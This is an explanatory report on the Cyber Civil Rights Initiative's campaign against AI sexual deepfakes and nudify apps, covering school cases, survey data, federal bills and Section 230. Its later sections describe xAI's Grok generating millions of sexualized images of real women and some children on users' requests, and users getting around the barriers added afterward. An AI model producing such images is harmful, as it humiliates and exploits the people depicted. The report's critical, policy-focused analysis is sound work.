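# The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative on AI Sexual Deepfakes and Nudify Apps

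## CCRI and the spread of AI-made sexual images

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns against image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person, real or fake, without consent. When CCRI began in the early 2010s, it focused on real photographs, which former partners and strangers could post online in most states without committing a crime. Anyone with a phone can now use AI to make a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake sexual image or video of an identifiable person. Many people use a nudify app, an app, website or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. CCRI wants the law to punish those who spread such images, let victims sue, and give technology companies less protection from liability.

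### Origins and services

In 2012 Holly Jacobs, a graduate student in Florida, was searching her name every morning to see which new sites had her intimate photos. She had shared them with a partner she trusted, and after they broke up he put them on porn sites and sent them to her family and the students she taught. Police and lawyers told her that none of this was illegal. Mary Anne Franks, then a law professor in Miami, told the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) that Jacobs had read one of her articles and came to her office with a binder documenting the abuse. Jacobs said it should be illegal and asked Franks to help change the law. Franks brought in Danielle Citron, another law professor, whose essay "Cyber Civil Rights" gave the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative its name.

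Accounts differ on whether CCRI dates from 2012 or 2013 because it absorbed a campaign that began before the organization was formed. According to the University of Miami's *Cyber Civil Rights Initiative Joins Miami Law* (2015), Jacobs launched the campaign, End Revenge Porn, in August 2012 and later folded it into CCRI. Franks says CCRI itself was formed in 2013.

Jacobs was CCRI's first president. Franks, now at George Washington University, is the current president and also directs its work on legislation and technology policy. Citron, at the University of Virginia, is vice president. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined the board in 2019. He had helped develop PhotoDNA, software that recognizes known child abuse images so that platforms can stop people from uploading them again. Franks recalls in UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, a tenth-anniversary conversation among the three,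 that the group had law professors but no technologist before Farid joined.

CCRI divides its work into law, technology and social change. The legal work started with a model criminal statute that Franks posted on a law blog in 2013. Readers replied that she hated free speech and would destroy the internet to protect women who had made bad choices. She refined the draft in response but still held that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, leaves room for such a law. Three states had criminal laws on the subject when she began, 48 had them by August 2023, and all 50 by 2025. The count is solid, but it is harder to say how much of the change CCRI caused, since the story comes mostly from its own leaders. Franks herself grants that some of the laws are poor, and most of them did not cover sexual deepfakes. In her March 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement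 of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, Franks (2024) could point to only a handful of states with laws against them.

On the technology side, CCRI presses companies to change their rules. Reddit, Facebook and Twitter all banned nonconsensual sexual images in 2015, and Google and Microsoft agreed to remove them from search results on request. The social side covers training, public education and support for victims, mainly through a 24-hour Image Abuse Helpline. CCRI says the helpline has served more than 20,000 callers since 2013. The Joyful Heart Foundation, which supports survivors of sexual violence, lists it as free and open to victims of deepfakes. These services are mainly for adults. CCRI refers minors to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an important limit because many of the known AI cases come from schools.

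### From face swaps to one-photo tools

The word "deepfake" entered public use in 2017, when a Reddit user going by that name put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. The technique required an existing video, many pictures of the target, and some technical skill. Ordinary people, such as coworkers and classmates, had some accidental protection because they usually didn't have thousands of pictures online, as film stars did.

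A nudify app takes that protection away. The user supplies one photo of a clothed person, perhaps from a social media profile, and the software keeps the victim's face but replaces the clothes with an invented naked body. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a study by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that researches children's media use, says this takes minutes and little technical skill. Some tools also produce video. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, said in an Associated Press report carried by PBS that users now need no technical expertise "whatsoever". Franks told Congress that users don't need a photo at all for famous people, because a general image generator can already draw them from a written description.

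The change also made an old piece of advice obsolete. For years people had told victims that they should never have taken nude pictures. CCRI always rejected this as victim-blaming, but it was at least a precaution someone could take. The equivalent precaution against a nudify app is to have no photographs of one's face online.

### The Taylor Swift images

The best-known case began in January 2024, when users of the message board 4chan and the messaging service Telegram made sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, using tools that included Microsoft's text-to-image generator. The images then spread to X, formerly Twitter, where one post drew about 47 million views before X suspended the account behind it. X said it was removing the images and acting against the accounts that had posted them, and it blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya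 Nadella, called the images "alarming and terrible", and the company tightened the filters on its image tool.

Swift was about as well placed as any victim could be. She had lawyers, many fans reporting posts, and the attention of two chief executives, but people still viewed the images tens of millions of times before any of this helped. No platform is likely to block searches for a private citizen's name, either.

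When Franks testified seven weeks later, she used the case to show how material from obscure forums reaches a mass audience, and how ordinary commercial software can produce it. She said many mainstream AI services could make sexual images of people, including minors, without their consent. Two winters later Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced such images in great numbers. Franks also claimed more broadly that people use these images to "punish, silence, and humiliate women" and so push them out of public life. A singer as prominent as Swift is an odd test of that claim, since she stayed in public life. It is more convincing for people who can be made to leave a job or a school.

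### What happens in schools

In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey took pictures of more than 30 female classmates from social media and ran them through a nudify app. The girls described the humiliation of still having to attend classes with those boys. According to Common Sense Media, the only punishment was one boy's temporary suspension. The same report mentions a Louisiana middle school that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends. Two cases are not enough to show how schools generally respond, but in both, the school left the girls to bear most or all of the consequences.

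Surveys give differing estimates of how common this is. The newest covers educators, and *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reported in November 2026 that many of them are not well versed in the risk. The most recent large survey of teenagers is Common Sense Media's, which questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025. Eight percent said they had made AI-generated sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). That category is wider than sexual deepfakes because it includes fictional characters and pictures of oneself. But among teens who had made such content or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. Two-thirds of all the teens surveyed were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a deepfake without their consent.

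The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, is the best source on change over time because it asked the same question in two surveys. In summer 2024 it surveyed 1,316 high school students, of whom 40% had heard of some kind of deepfake shared at their school in the past year and 15% had heard of a sexual one (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024). Eleven percent of teachers and 7% of parents had also heard of a sexual deepfake. The summer 2025 survey reached 1,030 students. K-12 Dive reports that 36% of them knew of a problem with deepfakes at school, and 12% knew of one with sexual deepfakes.

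Both numbers fell by three or four points. With samples of this size, that is near the limit of what chance alone could produce, so the results show no sign of growth but don't establish a decline. The question also counts hearsay. Every student in a school can hear about a single incident, so a school with five incidents may look the same in the data as a school with one. In 2025, fewer than a quarter of teachers said their school had issued a policy on sexual deepfakes.

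One study found much higher rates than these. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 online and found that 55.3% had created at least one image with a nudification tool, while 36.3% said that someone had made such an image of them without their consent. A 2025 survey by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, put direct victims at 6%. Sampling error on 557 people is about four percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap. A broader definition doesn't explain it either, because images from nudify apps are only part of the sexual content that Common Sense Media asked about, so Steel's figure for makers should be the lower of the two. The recruitment or the questions must differ in some way. Until somebody repeats the result, the lower figures are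 the ones to rely on. Even at 6%, a class of twenty would include more than one victim on average.

### Why CCRI says "digital forgery"

CCRI calls a sexual deepfake a "sexually explicit digital forgery". CCRI's *Guiding the Narrative* defines this as a manipulated photo or video that falsely shows an actual person nude or engaged in sexual conduct and is "virtually indistinguishable" from an authentic one. Franks says that CCRI proposed the term "digital forgery" in 2019, and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue in federal court, adopted it.

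CCRI objects to the term "deepfake porn" for two reasons. "Deepfake" comes from the pseudonym of a man who made such material, and CCRI tries not to describe abuse in words that abusers chose. "Porn" suggests that the people shown consented. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, an opinion on criminal law reform, make the same objection and add that victims struggle to name what happened to them when the available words convey consent and sexual gratification. Sophie Maddocks, a media researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The 19th (2024) that "deepfakes" repeats the mistake of "revenge porn", a term that put blame on victims by implying they had provoked the abuse. "Forgery", by contrast, conveys that someone committed a wrong.

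The preference has never been strict. In 2023 the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's FAQ used the term "synthetic NDII" (NDII stands for nonconsensual distribution of intimate images), and Franks repeatedly said "deepfake porn" in her testimony, presumably because members of Congress knew the phrase. She and Citron had made the same compromise in 2014 when they put "revenge porn" in the title of a law review article.

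A more serious problem is that "forgery" makes realism part of the definition. A crude image that everyone at school recognizes as fake may humiliate its target badly, but the definition excludes it. Mohlin (2025), in a survey of state criminal laws, criticizes definitions that depend on how realistic an image is or what technology produced it, and would define the offense by what the image depicts and the harm it does to the victim. CCRI's choice makes better sense as constitutional caution. US courts give wide protection to parody and satire, and a law limited to images that look real stays closer to fraud, defamation and counterfeiting, which get much less.

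### Whether a label removes the harm

Franks told Congress that clearly labeling a sexual deepfake as fake does not remedy the harm, and that the law should say so. She mainly argues that the harm does not depend on deceiving viewers, since people in sexual deepfakes report feeling exposed, humiliated and alienated from their own bodies whether or not the material carries a label. She also argues that labels get lost as copies spread, and that repeating a falsehood, even to correct it, makes people more likely to remember it as true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

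Franks's own example is MrDeepFakes, a website whose name made clear that everything on it was fake. The point about lost labels doesn't apply on the site itself, and the illusory truth effect seems a stretch, since most research on it concerns repeated factual statements, not videos that people seek out as fakes. The argument about humiliation is still strong. A woman who learns that thousands of strangers are watching a convincing video of her being used sexually gets little comfort from the fact that they know it is fake, because they came for her likeness. The label does help in another way, since an employer who sees it has less reason to think that she made a sex tape. Franks goes too far when she calls the harm of fake images "virtually indistinguishable" from that of real ones. The article she cites there dates from 2017 and is about real images.

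Some young people think sexual images are less harmful if they are fake. Education Week (2025) reported a Thorn survey in which 9% of young people saw no harm in deepfake nudes, mainly because the images are not real. Common Sense Media found that, among teens who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 23% thought it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt", while 52% disagreed. Yet 82% of the same group wanted it to be illegal to make such content of someone without permission. These are mostly onlookers' opinions, so they are weak evidence of how victims feel, but they suggest that labeling an image as fake may reassure its maker more than the person in it.

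A sexual image is harder to call abuse if its maker never shows it to anyone. No copy can lose its label, no viewer can misremember it, and a victim who never finds out feels no humiliation. The argument that it is still abuse has to be that using someone's likeness this way without her consent wrongs her even if she never knows. CCRI's umbrella definition includes creation without distribution, but the minimum federal law that Franks proposed in 2024 covered only intentional distribution. She also praised the DEFIANCE Act for covering production and possession as well.

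A further, practical argument is that private images tend not to stay private. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an interview study with perpetrators and victims, all ten perpetrators had shared images as well as made them, most often by direct message. That sample is too small to show how often creators share images, and researchers are least likely to find the men who keep theirs to themselves. But even an unshared image can be used as a threat, and CCRI counts threats to distribute fake images as sextortion. The case for acting against creation alone therefore rests partly on preventing sharing and threats, and partly on a moral claim about consent that surveys cannot confirm or refute.

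### Section 230

Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. A victim can therefore sue the person who posted an image, but a suit against the site or service that stores or displays it will usually fail, and state prosecutors face much the same obstacle. This protection does not extend to federal criminal law, which is one reason CCRI spent years asking Congress to pass a federal criminal law even though nearly every state already had its own.

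## Criminal penalties and the DEFIANCE Act's right to sue

In her March 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, Franks argued for criminal penalties mainly as a way to prevent sexual deepfakes, and only secondarily because of Section 230. She said the deepfakes do severe, irreversible damage because an image may never disappear once it is online. A victim who sues and wins can get money, a restraining order or an order to take the image down, but by then strangers may have copies. Franks therefore wanted the law above all to stop people from doing this, and she thought the threat of prison would do that better than "the remote and abstract possibility of being sued". She added that lawsuits take money, time and resources that many victims do not have.

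The claim that the harm lasts is hard to dispute. Franks told Nixon Peabody that Jacobs could send takedown notices to 500 sites and find 500 more the next day. The point about the cost of suing is also sound, and Nixon Peabody represents victims for free. But a law can ease that problem by making losing defendants pay victims' legal fees. The claim that prison deters better than lawsuits still needs evidence.

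### The 2017 survey

Franks's evidence is a nationwide online survey that CCRI published in 2017. Respondents who admitted to sharing someone's sexual images without consent chose from more than a dozen answers about what might have stopped them, and 60% said that harsh criminal penalties would have been the most effective deterrent.

This is weak support. The testimony gives the percentage but not how many people admitted to the abuse, and those willing to admit it may differ from those who aren't. The people who admitted it were also guessing afterward about a choice they never faced. Because all of them had committed the abuse, the survey can't show what deters people who considered it and stopped. It also covered real images, years before nudify apps were common, and a boy who thinks of a fake nude as a joke may not think about the law at all.

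Franks concedes part of this. A footnote in her testimony quotes her 2017 article, which says that solid evidence of deterrence is "hard to come by" and that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. That is in tension with a survey about *harsh* penalties. If certainty matters more, a two-year sentence that nobody expects to serve may deter less than a lawsuit that a determined victim can start on her own. But the footnote also says that most people fear jail more than lawsuits, and someone with no money has little to lose in a lawsuit. Franks's conclusion is plausible, mostly for these reasons rather than because of the survey.

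### What CCRI said about the DEFIANCE Act

CCRI applauded the DEFIANCE Act in 2024, and Franks liked that it applied to more than just the people who share sexual deepfakes. But the act offered only a civil remedy. Franks said this would "severely limit" its effectiveness and recommended adding a criminal penalty.

Her model was H.R. 3106, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which CCRI had worked on with its sponsor, Representative Joe Morelle. She called it the strongest bill Congress had seen. It would have made it illegal to share a sexual deepfake, or threaten to, with intent to harass or harm the person shown or with reckless disregard for whether sharing it would harm them. It would also have let victims sue. Franks asked Congress to pass the SHIELD Act at the same time. That bill, which CCRI had helped draft, would have made sharing *real* private images a federal crime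 for the first time.

### Who could sue, and for what

Victims have had one federal right to sue since 2022, when Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act. They can sue whoever disclosed their intimate images without consent, but the law does not mention altered images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, describes it as unsettled whether the 2022 law covers them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act itself lists "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, which suggests that the 2022 law excludes fakes, since it uses only the first phrase. But the newer Act also defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, which suggests the opposite. A victim who sues over a deepfake today may therefore have to pay lawyers to argue over whether the 2022 law applies.

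The DEFIANCE Act would settle this in her favor. Under the current text, the U.S. Congress's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), the person in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly:

- shared it;
- made it or possessed it, intending to share it;
- asked for it and received it; or
- made it with no plan to share it.

The defendant must also have known that the person depicted did not consent, or have recklessly disregarded that possibility. Someone who made a fake with no plan to share it is liable only if he also knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it harmed the victim or was reasonably likely to. Someone who keeps a fake is not liable if he neither made it nor asked for it and doesn't plan to share it. The image must look authentic to a reasonable person, though a label calling it fake is no defense.

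A victim could claim either her actual losses and the defendant's profits, or a fixed $150,000 without having to prove a loss. The fixed sum rises to $250,000 if the abuse was connected to actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could also recover her legal costs, and the court could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the image. She would have ten years to sue, starting when she discovers the violation or turns 18, whichever is later. A lawsuit could draw more attention to the fake, but the court could let her use a pseudonym, seal filings that identify her and keep the images in its own custody.

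The bill that Franks praised was broader in some ways. AGORA's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), a copy of the January 2024 text in a database of AI legislation, covers people who solicit a fake even if they never receive one, and people who make a fake whether or not it is likely to cause harm. But it sets fixed damages at $150,000 in every case. CCRI does not seem to have taken a public position on the current version, so its praise from 2024 is not an endorsement of these changes.

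### An example from a school

Suppose a 17-year-old boy puts a photo of a 16-year-old classmate through a nudify app and posts the result in a group chat. One friend had asked him for it, and another forwards it to a second chat. All three know the girl never agreed.

Under the DEFIANCE Act, the girl's parents could sue the boy on her behalf for making and sharing the image, the first friend for requesting and receiving it, and the second for passing it on. Students who only saw it in the chat would not be liable. The family could claim $150,000 without proving expenses such as therapy bills, or $250,000 if the boy made and shared the image as part of harassing her. If her parents chose not to sue, she could still do so until she turned 28.

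The victim could have trouble collecting damages, since few 17-year-olds have $150,000 and the bill has no provision making a defendant's parents pay. An order to delete the image might matter more to her than the money. If the fake had come from an anonymous account, she might have nobody to sue. According to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to determine who made an image. These limits support Franks's view that a civil remedy is not enough.

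### The 2025 federal crime

The boy may also have committed a federal crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law after Franks testified. Congress passed it on April 28, 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately and cover both real images and deepfakes.

When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it and either intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. For a deepfake, they must also prove that the person depicted did not consent to publication. In addition, the image must not show a matter of public concern, and the person must not have voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. The last condition is supposed to exempt consensual pornography, but Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) finds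 its scope far from clear.

For images of minors, prosecutors must instead show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a deepfake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. The Act does not cover material that already violates certain child exploitation laws, so prosecutors would have to charge the most explicit fakes of children under those laws.

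The school example could depend heavily on the word "publish", which the Act does not define. The Congressional Research Service points out that a court might not count a message to one person as publishing. One federal court has taken a broader view in a case about Twitter's direct messages, but judges may resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. This could be a serious gap, because the perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* shared images mostly by direct message. The DEFIANCE Act uses "disclose", which more naturally covers showing something to one person.

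The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives CCRI much of what it wanted. If the DEFIANCE Act passed now, it would add a right to sue to the existing criminal penalty, the combination Franks recommended. The new crime also covers much of what the SHIELD Act was meant to cover, but it does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake and neither publishes it nor threatens to. CCRI did not welcome the Act as a whole. Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos* reported that CCRI called the rule requiring platforms to remove images within 48 hours "highly susceptible to misuse".

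Franks also objects to the Act's exception for people who appear in the image themselves, which she calls "a major flaw". The exception allows a person to publish an intimate image "of himself or herself". She accepts that Congress was trying not to criminalize teenagers who share selfies. But a man who films himself having sex with his girlfriend could argue that the exception lets him post the video because he is in it too. A court could limit the exception to images that show only the publisher, but the wording doesn't clearly require that.

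The exception is less of a problem for deepfakes, because the maker usually doesn't appear in the image. Franks warns that a maker could edit himself in, though the image would then be evidence that shows his face. The exception is a bigger threat to victims like Jacobs, whose former partners share real images.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment is the main constitutional obstacle to punishing people for sexual deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act restricts images because of what they show, so a court might uphold it only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling government interest. Some critics think it reaches too far. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, warns that the law could cover people who message joke images to friends, and one of its examples involves a Smurf. That example is weak because the law covers deepfakes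 only if they could fool a reasonable person. A realistic sexual fake that mocks a politician is a harder case, because its maker could argue that it concerns a public matter, and the Act doesn't explain how courts should decide.

Franks replies that the law has long punished harmful falsehoods that people take to be true. Her main examples are defamation and fraud, and she adds that criminal laws against impersonation, counterfeiting and forgery have never raised serious constitutional objections. A convincing sexual deepfake falsely depicts someone's body or actions, so she would treat it the same way.

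This works well when someone passes off a fake as real, but less well when everyone knows the image is fake, because fraud and defamation depend on people believing the falsehood. Franks wants the law to cover labeled deepfakes too, and for these she cites two other precedents. One is "false light", which allows people to sue over offensive and misleading portrayals of them. The other is the federal ban on "morphed" child pornography, which puts real children's faces on adults' bodies. Neither settles whether the law can criminalize labeled deepfakes of adults, since false light leads to damages, not prison, and courts accept restrictions to protect children that they might not accept for adults.

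Court rulings so far favor Franks's side. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, most under the strictest constitutional test. The Congressional Research Service notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has some of the same safeguards, including demanding requirements about what the defendant knew or intended. But those state laws developed around real images, where the government can say it is protecting privacy. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) argues that privacy-based laws can't regulate synthetic images. A fake nude exposes nothing true about its subject, so a court would need another reason to uphold the law, such as protecting people's reputations or their control over their own likeness. Extending the existing cases this way seems reasonable for realistic fakes of private people.

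### Do victims need a new right to sue?

The DEFIANCE Act has support from groups that usually worry about speech restrictions. Public Knowledge, which warned that the TAKE IT DOWN Act could threaten free expression, calls the DEFIANCE Act targeted. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* asks people to phone Congress to support it. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of where members of Congress stand, the Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version because it would have little effect on valuable speech. The tracker also lists OpenAI as a supporter. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, likes that the bill puts liability on the makers and sharers of the images and not on platforms.

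The best argument for a right to sue is that victims can use it without waiting for the police. Prosecutors may decline a case because they are busy, or because the suspect is 15. A victim can decide for herself whether to sue, has a lower standard of proof to meet than a prosecutor, and can win compensation. Representative Laurel Lee, a Republican who leads the DEFIANCE Act in the House with Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, said in The Hill that it and the TAKE IT DOWN Act would "complement" each other.

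The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, arguing that Congress should enforce and improve existing laws instead. The same argument could apply to the DEFIANCE Act, since victims can already sue for defamation and perhaps under the 2022 law. But victims can't rely on either option while the reach of the 2022 law is unsettled and a label identifying an image as fake might defeat a defamation claim. The objection is stronger for fakes that nobody shares, because the bill would create liability where defamation law has none.

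Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, raised a different concern in June 2024, that the earlier version was too broad and could expose platforms to many lawsuits even if they were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. The current text gives little reason to expect this, because it requires a defendant to have acted knowingly and says that it does not limit other federal laws, which would include Section 230. Hosts would therefore probably keep most of their protection, but it is less clear whether a victim could sue an AI company whose own system made the image.

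### Stalled in the House

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without amendment by unanimous consent on January 13, 2026, according to *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation. The House has not voted on it. A matching House bill had 53 cosponsors by April, as Legisletter's *H.R. 3562* shows, but had not left the Judiciary Committee.

In July, DeFrank (2026) reported in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* that Ocasio-Cortez blamed the delay on her name being on the bill. The bill's easy passage in the Senate is consistent with her explanation but doesn't prove it. Hardly anyone has argued against the bill in public. By early December, Semblen had found eight members of Congress who supported it in their own words and none who opposed it, with the other 525 not on record.

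Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a House vote on the bill (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill*, 2026). As of December 2, the House had not voted. Fight for the Future says that Speaker Mike Johnson decides whether the vote happens, and that supporters will have to start again in the next Congress if the House breaks for December without one.

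## Whether AI developers and app stores should be liable

Even when a victim has the right to sue, the person who made the fake may be anonymous, or may be a 17-year-old with no money. The company that supplied the software is easier to find and can usually pay. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Preventing Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA)*, from September 2023, lists the group's recommendations for technology companies.

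Above all, CCRI wanted companies to build consent safeguards into "all tools and services", so that no user could generate or share an intimate image of another person, real or synthetic, without that person's consent. It said that ticking a box to claim consent was not enough. It also asked companies to adopt rules against making sexual deepfakes, watermark synthetic images and pay for a yearly outside audit. It said companies that fell short should pay fines, with the money going to victims, researchers and support groups. CCRI also called for Section 230 reform to end the industry's "use of recklessness as a design concept".

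The central demand is strict. Software can't determine from a photo whether the person in it agreed, so an image generator would have to refuse to sexualize any photo of a real person, even when users upload pictures of themselves. That seems a small loss. The proposed fines are harder to defend because they cover every item on the list, including a ban on screenshots of intimate images, which no company can fully enforce.

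### What Grok produced

In December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the site's chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, would edit a photo of a real woman to show her in a transparent bikini or wearing nothing but oil. DiResta and Szóka (2026) explain in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that users could request the image in a reply to the woman. Grok then posted it there, and X notified her each time.

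The best-known estimate, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X in that time. It classified the sample with the help of AI and checked it by hand.

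With a sample that large, chance hardly affects the main figure. The estimate for children must rest on only about 100 sampled images, so chance could move it by a fifth in either direction. A bigger problem is that the images counted as "sexualized" may include some of people who aren't real or who agreed to them, since the image often doesn't show this. Musk, for example, asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini. The *New York Times* made a lower estimate. CyberScoop's *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes* gives it as at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women out of 4.4 million images in nine days. That is 41%, compared with 65% in the other study, although the *Times* figure leaves out men and children.

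Three million is therefore probably too high a count of sexual deepfakes on X, but it also leaves out images people made privately on Grok's own website, where researchers got more graphic results. Even the lower estimate is 200,000 images a day. Some campaigners have overstated the numbers further. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) refers to 3.5 million *people*, but a count of images can't show how many people were in them.

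### How xAI and governments responded

Musk first said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. As complaints grew, xAI limited image generation to paying users, and critics accused it of charging for abuse. On January 14 Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. About two weeks into the controversy, xAI added technical barriers, though some users could get around them. xAI could instead have switched off image generation until engineers had fixed the problem. DiResta and Szóka contrast its response with that of Google, which did this after its Gemini model produced historically absurd pictures of Nazis.

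Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and several other countries opened investigations. California's attorney general also began an investigation. 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, alleging that Grok was "encouraging this behavior by design" and asking how the company would stop it, according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). In late November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over its handling of sexualized images on Grok.

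### Why Franks thinks Section 230 does not protect xAI

Franks set out her view in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*. With the wording of the statute filled in, her argument runs like this:

1. Section 230 stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that *someone else* provided.
2. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as one of its providers.
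3. A Grok user supplies a photo and an instruction, but Grok generates the new image. xAI is therefore partly responsible for creating it.
4. xAI can't use Section 230 as a defense against claims over that image.

Franks said that "some kind of contribution" to the content is enough to lose Section 230 protection. Courts have required more. *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses a case against Roommates.com, which made users answer discriminatory questions about whom they would live with. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the questionnaire, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged illegality of the resulting profiles. The court held that Section 230 did protect an open comment box where users could write what they liked.

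xAI could argue that Grok's prompt box is just as neutral. But Roommates.com users wrote every word that appeared in their comments, while a Grok user types a few words and the software invents a body. The invented body is what makes the image abusive, so Franks's argument works even under the stricter test. A second appeals court has refused to apply Section 230 where a company's own processing of public records allegedly introduced the errors, which also helps her. DiResta and Szóka agree that Grok develops its images at least "in part".

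Villanueva was writing about Grok's answers to factual questions, and says no court has yet set a clear rule for those. The Grok rulings so far don't settle the matter for images either. The argument also doesn't cover fakes that someone makes with another company's tool and posts on X, because X is then only the host and has its usual protection.

### What a victim would still have to prove

Without Section 230 blocking her lawsuit, a victim still has to show that xAI broke a law. Franks accepts that this is difficult for fake images, which privacy law doesn't readily cover. She told The Politic that for false information, "we need a different theory".

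The 2025 federal crime is hard to apply to AI developers because it punishes people who *knowingly* publish an intimate image, and Grok can post one in seconds without any xAI employee seeing it. DiResta and Szóka think prosecutors could conceivably charge a platform but would struggle to prove actual knowledge. They also say the law's removal rules are aimed at social networks and don't require Grok to refuse a request. The DEFIANCE Act, if it passed, would raise the same question of what the company knew.

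xAI is most exposed over images of children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy researcher interviewed in Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, points out that turning a real child's photo into sexual abuse material has been a federal crime for 30 years. Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions.

According to CyberScoop, a class action filed in California in January 2026 involves at least 100 people, who say that xAI's executives knew Grok could make these images. They point to a "spicy" option for risqué content and a lack of safeguards that are standard elsewhere in the industry. Pfefferkorn supports part of this. She says that months earlier, people training Grok had told Business Insider that they saw many requests for sexual images of children. If so, xAI knew about the *kind* of misuse, which would help a victim argue that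 the company designed its product carelessly but would do less to prove a crime that requires knowledge of a particular image.

The lawsuit's claim is too strong if it means that Grok did whatever users asked. Reuters counted 102 requests for bikini edits in ten minutes and found that Grok complied with about one in five. A filter may have blocked the other requests, or Grok may have been unreliable.

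Many of the images may also have been legal. Franks told The Verge in January that the specifics of what US law prohibits are "pretty murky". George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) also quotes her as unsure whether the images were "crossing the line into actual nudity and sexual situations". An ordinary bikini picture probably doesn't cross that line, even if the woman never agreed to it and feels humiliated. It also wouldn't meet CCRI's own definition of a digital forgery, which requires nudity or sexual conduct. Researchers found fully nude images and images of victims covered in bodily fluids, and both kinds are much more likely to be illegal. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many of the 3 million were like these.

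### The case for blaming the user

Musk says the people who type the requests are responsible. xAI took this position to court in July 2026, when it sued a Grok user whose victims were suing the company. It argues that its terms of service oblige him to cover the company's costs from their lawsuits. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes xAI's filing, in which the company says that its terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". The company also says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

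Users clearly can be liable, but that doesn't excuse xAI. Scott Shapiro, a Yale law professor, told The Politic that the company put guardrails on other things and "just chose not to do it" here. Catching users also depends on the company's help. In another lawsuit, a Wyoming girl alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11. According to the suit, xAI reported only the original photo and didn't answer when police asked for the generated images and the data that would have identified him. If that is true, a policy of punishing users failed in this case because xAI didn't help.

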